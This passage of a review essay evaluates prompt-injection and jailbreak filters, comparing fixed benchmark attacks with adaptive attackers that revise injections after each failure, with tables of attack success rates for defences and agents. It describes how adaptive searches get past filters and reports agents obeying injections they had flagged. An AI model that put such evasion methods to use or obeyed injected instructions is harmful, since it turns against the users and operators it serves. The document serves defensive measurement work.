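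Attacks from excluded families show a larger effect. When training used a fixed collection of 50 techniques, 49% of these attacks still got past the filter at the end. That fell to 38% when the collection grew without feedback from the current filter, and to 26% when the attacker used that feedback to expand it. Variety and choosing attacks that expose the filter's current weaknesses therefore both seem to matter. The settings list only one random seed, so another run might change these figures by several points.

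Sangfor's results also suggest that the choice of examples matters more than the number. For gambling, training on 2,740 selected examples gave an F1 of 98.6, slightly better than the 97.3 from all 4,000. The selection favoured examples that the old filter got wrong or classified with low confidence, but it also needed some easy ones. With only the difficult examples, F1 was 90.1 and the false-positive rate was 8.8% instead of 1.5%.

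A developer's ability to generate training examples also limits their variety. Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats it faced in about its first two months. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that generated its examples were also weak in that language.

### Training on explicit attacks alone

None of these experiments directly tests whether a filter that improves on explicit attacks also improves on evasions, which is the question that matters most for an easy-tier score. DARWIN-Guard trained on both in every round. WildGuard was also trained on roughly equal numbers of plain and disguised attacks, so its small drop between tiers doesn't show what either kind contributed.

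Sangfor's second, third and fourth updates come closest to testing whether training on explicit attacks helps a filter catch evasions. They added harmful content that used no jailbreak technique, and Ming and colleagues tested the filter on role-play and mathematical notation before it trained on either. Between v1 and v4, F1 on Sangfor's own test sets rose from 57 to 67 for mathematical notation and stayed at 87 for role-play. On the published attacks, recall rose from 75% to 80% for role-play but fell from 64% to 59% for mathematical notation. The added training therefore brought no consistent benefit. However, the new content was narrow, and the original filter had already trained on some public data that included disguised attacks, so broader training on explicit attacks might have helped more.

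The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues tested caught nearly all known jailbreaks without being trained on them, but it missed many narrative rewrites. This result comes from one training set, so it doesn't show whether training on additional explicit attacks would have helped the probe catch the narratives.

Researchers could test this by training copies of the same base model on, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 explicit attacks, with the same harmless prompts each time, and measuring recall on both tiers at a fixed false-positive rate. The base model would need to have had no safety training on jailbreaks, or the experiment would repeat the problem with Sangfor's filter. If recall on both tiers rose together, gains on explicit attacks would be a useful sign of progress on evasions, but only until recall on evasions levelled off. Researchers could then replace a tenth of the explicit attacks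 with disguised ones, drawn from either one technique or 50, to see how much variety a developer needs to add.

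## Does a fixed hard tier predict results against an adapting attacker?

Retraining a filter on disguised attacks can raise its score on a published hard tier, but the attacks in the tier don't change in response. A real attacker can see which attempts fail and change them. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority.

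A fixed tier also goes out of date, because developers can train on it and attackers change their methods. Once a tier is public, developers can train on its attacks or on similar ones, as PIGuard's developers did with BIPIA's training attacks. To track changes in attacks, Chen and colleagues dated 30,552 distinct injections from real websites and sorted them by attack type, place on the page and goal. They found 481 combinations of these features by the end of 2025 and another 133 in the first nine months of 2026. Role manipulation grew from 21% of injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. The new combinations may be rare, and they needn't be harder to detect, but a benchmark frozen at the end of 2025 would contain none of them. Researchers can at least use dated attacks to train a filter on older injections and test it on newer ones.

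### Seven defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same defences against fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks were five families of injection templates in AgentDojo. The adaptive attacks came from six automated methods that revise an injection after seeing how the defended agent responds. The paper is separate from *PIPETTE* but uses some of the same attack tools.

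Only two of the seven existing defences are input filters: PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's task after it. DataSentinel and MELON look for signs that a text has changed a model's behaviour. MetaSecAlign is a version of the agent's own model, trained to ignore injections. The table gives average attack success rates for agents built on two small models:

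| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
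| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 12.5% |

Of the seven defences, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate under fixed attacks and the highest under adaptive ones, on both models. Its rates under adaptive attacks were slightly higher than those for an agent with no defence. The difference is probably chance, but PIGuard clearly gave little protection against these adaptive attacks. Its worst result on Qwen3-4B rose from 5.7% under fixed attacks to 50.0% under adaptive ones. Averaged over all seven defences, the worst result rose from 21.7% to 41.8%.

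The fixed results poorly predicted how the defences ranked against adaptive attacks. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.19 on Qwen3-4B and −0.05 on Llama. Much of the mismatch comes from PIGuard, and without it tau rises to 0.67 and 0.33. These values are all imprecise because, with so few defences, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 even if the two rankings were unrelated.

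The ranking of the two filters reversed more consistently. PIGuard beat Prompt Guard on average under fixed attacks, but did worse in 11 of the 12 adaptive comparisons (six methods on two models). Even the ranking under fixed attacks depended on which templates were used. On Qwen3-4B, Prompt Guard stopped nearly every attack from three of the five families, but let 20% and 31% succeed in the other two. A benchmark with only those three families would have ranked Prompt Guard above PIGuard.

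He and colleagues also trained their own defence, RETA, which has the agent check each action against the user's task. It had the lowest average attack success rate in all four columns, between 1.8% and 3.8%. A defence that does well against fixed attacks can therefore also do well against adaptive ones, but the fixed results didn't predict which defences would. On Qwen3-4B, the three existing defences with fixed-attack success rates below 4% had adaptive rates of 12.5%, 20.8% and 33.8%.

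### How much of the gap comes from the choice of cases

The fixed figures cover 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run. He and colleagues chose the 40 from cases in which at least one simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended agent. Choosing vulnerable cases would raise attack success rates even if no attacker adapted.

The undefended agent provides a rough check. Its worst result on Qwen3-4B rose from 46.2% to 57.5%. Since there was no defence to get around, that 11-point rise must come from the choice of cases or from attack methods that are stronger in general. The average rise for the seven defences was 20 points, so these two causes could explain about half of it.

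Selecting vulnerable cases probably explains less of PIGuard's rise. An average fixed attack succeeded in about 140 of the 420 cases with no defence, and in about 14 with PIGuard. If those 14 were a random sample of the 140, fixed attacks would succeed against PIGuard about 10% of the time on a set of only vulnerable cases. The adaptive average was 33.8%, so selection might account for the rise from 3% to 10% and adaptation for most of the rest.

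This estimate depends on how PIGuard's failures were distributed. If all 14 were among the chosen 40, fixed attacks would succeed in 35% of those cases, and selection could explain the entire rise. That much overlap is unlikely, because the researchers selected cases on which the *undefended* agent failed. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the rise came from selection. The small set also makes the results imprecise, since a success rate of 50% on 40 cases has a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 65%.

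### Injections on web pages

*BrowseSafe++* provides a larger test of both detection and adaptation. Its test set has 9,175 pairs of web pages, identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Chen and colleagues gave filters each page as HTML (the page's source code), as Markdown (text with light formatting) and as an accessibility tree, the outline that browsers provide for screen readers. These are some of the results, with F1 first and then the false-positive rate:

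| Filter | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 / 1.4% | 93.3 / 7.4% | 93.0 / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 / 14.3% | 91.3 / 15.1% | 91.6 / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 / 21.0% | 89.0 / 21.2% | 89.7 / 19.1% |
| Jev 1.13 | 89.2 / 13.7% | 87.0 / 12.2% | 89.1 / 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 / 4.0% | 84.9 / 3.8% | 84.4 / 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 / 1.4% | 26.2 / 6.5% | 23.4 / 4.7% |

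BrowseSafe-Guard, the researchers' own 0.8-billion-parameter filter, had an advantage over the general models because it was trained on 29,500 other pairs from the same benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 of the rest but flagged about one clean page in seven. Half of the test pages contain injections, so F1 understates how much trouble those false alarms would cause on ordinary web traffic.

The filters ranked in a fairly similar order on HTML and Markdown, with a tau of 0.79. But switching from HTML to Markdown lowered recall more for some attacks than for others, even though both versions contained the full injection. Recall fell by four points for plain commands to ignore earlier instructions, compared with 14 to 16 points for role manipulation and two other types.

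A model may also follow an injection that it can detect. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify the pages and, in separate runs, carry out user tasks on them. The models followed injections in 11,035 runs, and in 74% of these the same model had flagged the page as an attack when classifying it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%.

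In these figures, an agent counts as following an injection if it obeyed any part of it, even if the attacker didn't get what they wanted. They still show that a model's score as a filter is a poor measure of its safety as an agent. They also give some reason to run a filter as a separate step, since a second copy of the same model could have stopped many of the injections the agent obeyed.

### Repeated attempts

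Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.1%, an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. A 0.1% average could mean that an attack always works on one task in 1,000 and never on the rest, in which case 100 repetitions would leave the success rate at 0.1%. An attacker who revises each failed attempt can instead succeed more often than independence would predict.

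Chen and colleagues measured the combined effect with a program called BrowseSafe-Adapt. It starts with an injection from the benchmark and revises it after each failure, making up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. They ran it against an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard screening the pages. The last column applies the formula to the filtered agent's first-attempt rate:

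| Attempts | Success, no filter | Success, with filter | Formula, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 10.4% |
| 16 | – | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 58.6% |

The filter blocked 94.5% of the pages with their original injections. Someone who took that figure as a forecast would expect about one attack in 18 to get past it. Yet after 64 attempts, injections that passed the filter had succeeded on 82.8% of all tasks. (The total in the table is slightly higher because 14 attacks achieved their goals even though the filter blocked the page. Some of those goals were only to disrupt the user's task.)

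Success also came much faster than the formula predicts. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain this, because they would make unrevised repetition do worse than the formula, so revision must have helped. Revision helped most at the start. Among tasks that the attacker hadn't yet succeeded on, the chance of success was about 12% per attempt from the second to the eighth, 3% from the ninth to the 16th, and 1.4% after that, presumably because the attacker had already succeeded on the easier tasks. Extrapolating from the first eight attempts would overestimate later success, and using the first attempt alone would greatly underestimate it.

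The filter did slow the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failure as 64 attempts. It also reduced the attacker's success rate on goals that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, from 82.1% to 66.7%. But the agent's task completion rate on clean pages fell from 97.9% to 91.2% because the filter sometimes blocked harmless pages.

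The same program attacked seven agents without a filter, so these results measure only the agents' own resistance:

| Agent | First attempt | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

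Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 on the first attempt but was far easier to hijack. Only six of 1,024 first attempts succeeded against Kimi K2, and only five against GPT-5.5. When fixed attacks succeed this rarely, a few chance results can decide the ranking.

### When an adaptive attack fails

At least one filter has remained effective under adaptive attack. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompted an ordinary language model to find and remove injected text in an agent's data. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the contaminated data in AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The researchers then used an automated method to develop new attacks against the protected agent. In the best of these, PromptArmor missed 2.26% of the contaminated data and wrongly flagged 0.70% of the clean data. The attackers achieved only 0.34% of their goals.

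The result could mean that a capable language model is much harder to evade than a small classifier such as PIGuard, but there are signs that the attack was weak. On an agent with no defence, the injections developed against PromptArmor succeeded only 37.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for injections developed by the same method without PromptArmor. PromptArmor also missed more of the injections developed without it (4.86%), although none of the missed ones succeeded. If the search had found ways to evade PromptArmor, the filter should have missed more of the injections developed against it.

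Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of a failed search in *RAISED*. Their method trains an agent to behave as though injections weren't there. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks on one model from 39.5% to 1.0%. PISmith, an adaptive attack tool, never succeeded against most of the combinations of model and defence that the researchers tested. PISmith learns from its successes, so in those cases it had no signal about which attempts were better. The researchers did not count this in RAISED's favour, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

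In the study by He and colleagues, success rates varied widely with the choice of adaptive method. Against PIGuard on Qwen3-4B, the six adaptive methods succeeded in between 22.5% and 50.0% of cases. Some adaptive methods were weaker than a fixed template. PISmith succeeded in 5% of cases against the *undefended* Llama agent, even though the researchers had picked those cases for being vulnerable. One family of fixed attacks had succeeded in 30.5% of the full set.

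An adaptive test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. A high success rate proves that a defence is weak, but a low one may only mean that the search for attacks was poor. Researchers can make a low result more convincing by using several attack methods, checking that each works on an undefended agent, and showing that more attempts would make little difference. Attack success against the agent with BrowseSafe-Guard was still rising between 16 and 64 attempts, so stopping at 16 would have made the filter look better than it was.

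### Uses for a fixed hard tier

Some attackers can't adapt. Someone who plants an injection on a public web page may never learn which agents read it or what they did. The relevant result for such attacks is the first row of the table for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, where the filter cut success by about two-thirds, from 41 tasks to 14. That is a smaller reduction than I would expect from a filter that blocked 94.5% of the pages. The injections it missed may have been more effective than average, or blocking a page may sometimes have given the attacker what they wanted.

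A fixed tier is also better for comparing versions of one filter. If recall on the same 1,000 evasions falls after an update, the developer knows that the filter's behavior has changed and can see which kinds of attack it now misses. In an adaptive test, each version faces different attacks, so a change in the result could come from the search for attacks. Either kind of test needs a fixed set of harmless inputs to measure false-positive rates.

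Fixed attacks can also serve as starting points for adaptive ones, as in BrowseSafe-Adapt. Researchers can then report success on the first attempt and after 8, 16 and 64 attempts on the same tasks, which avoids the problem with the 420 and 40 cases.

The fewer attempts an attacker can make, the more weight an operator should give to first-attempt results. Suspending accounts after a few flagged prompts may stop an attacker before they find a revision that gets past the filter. Suspension works less well if the attacker can download the same filter and practise on it privately, or can plant injections on many pages without an account.
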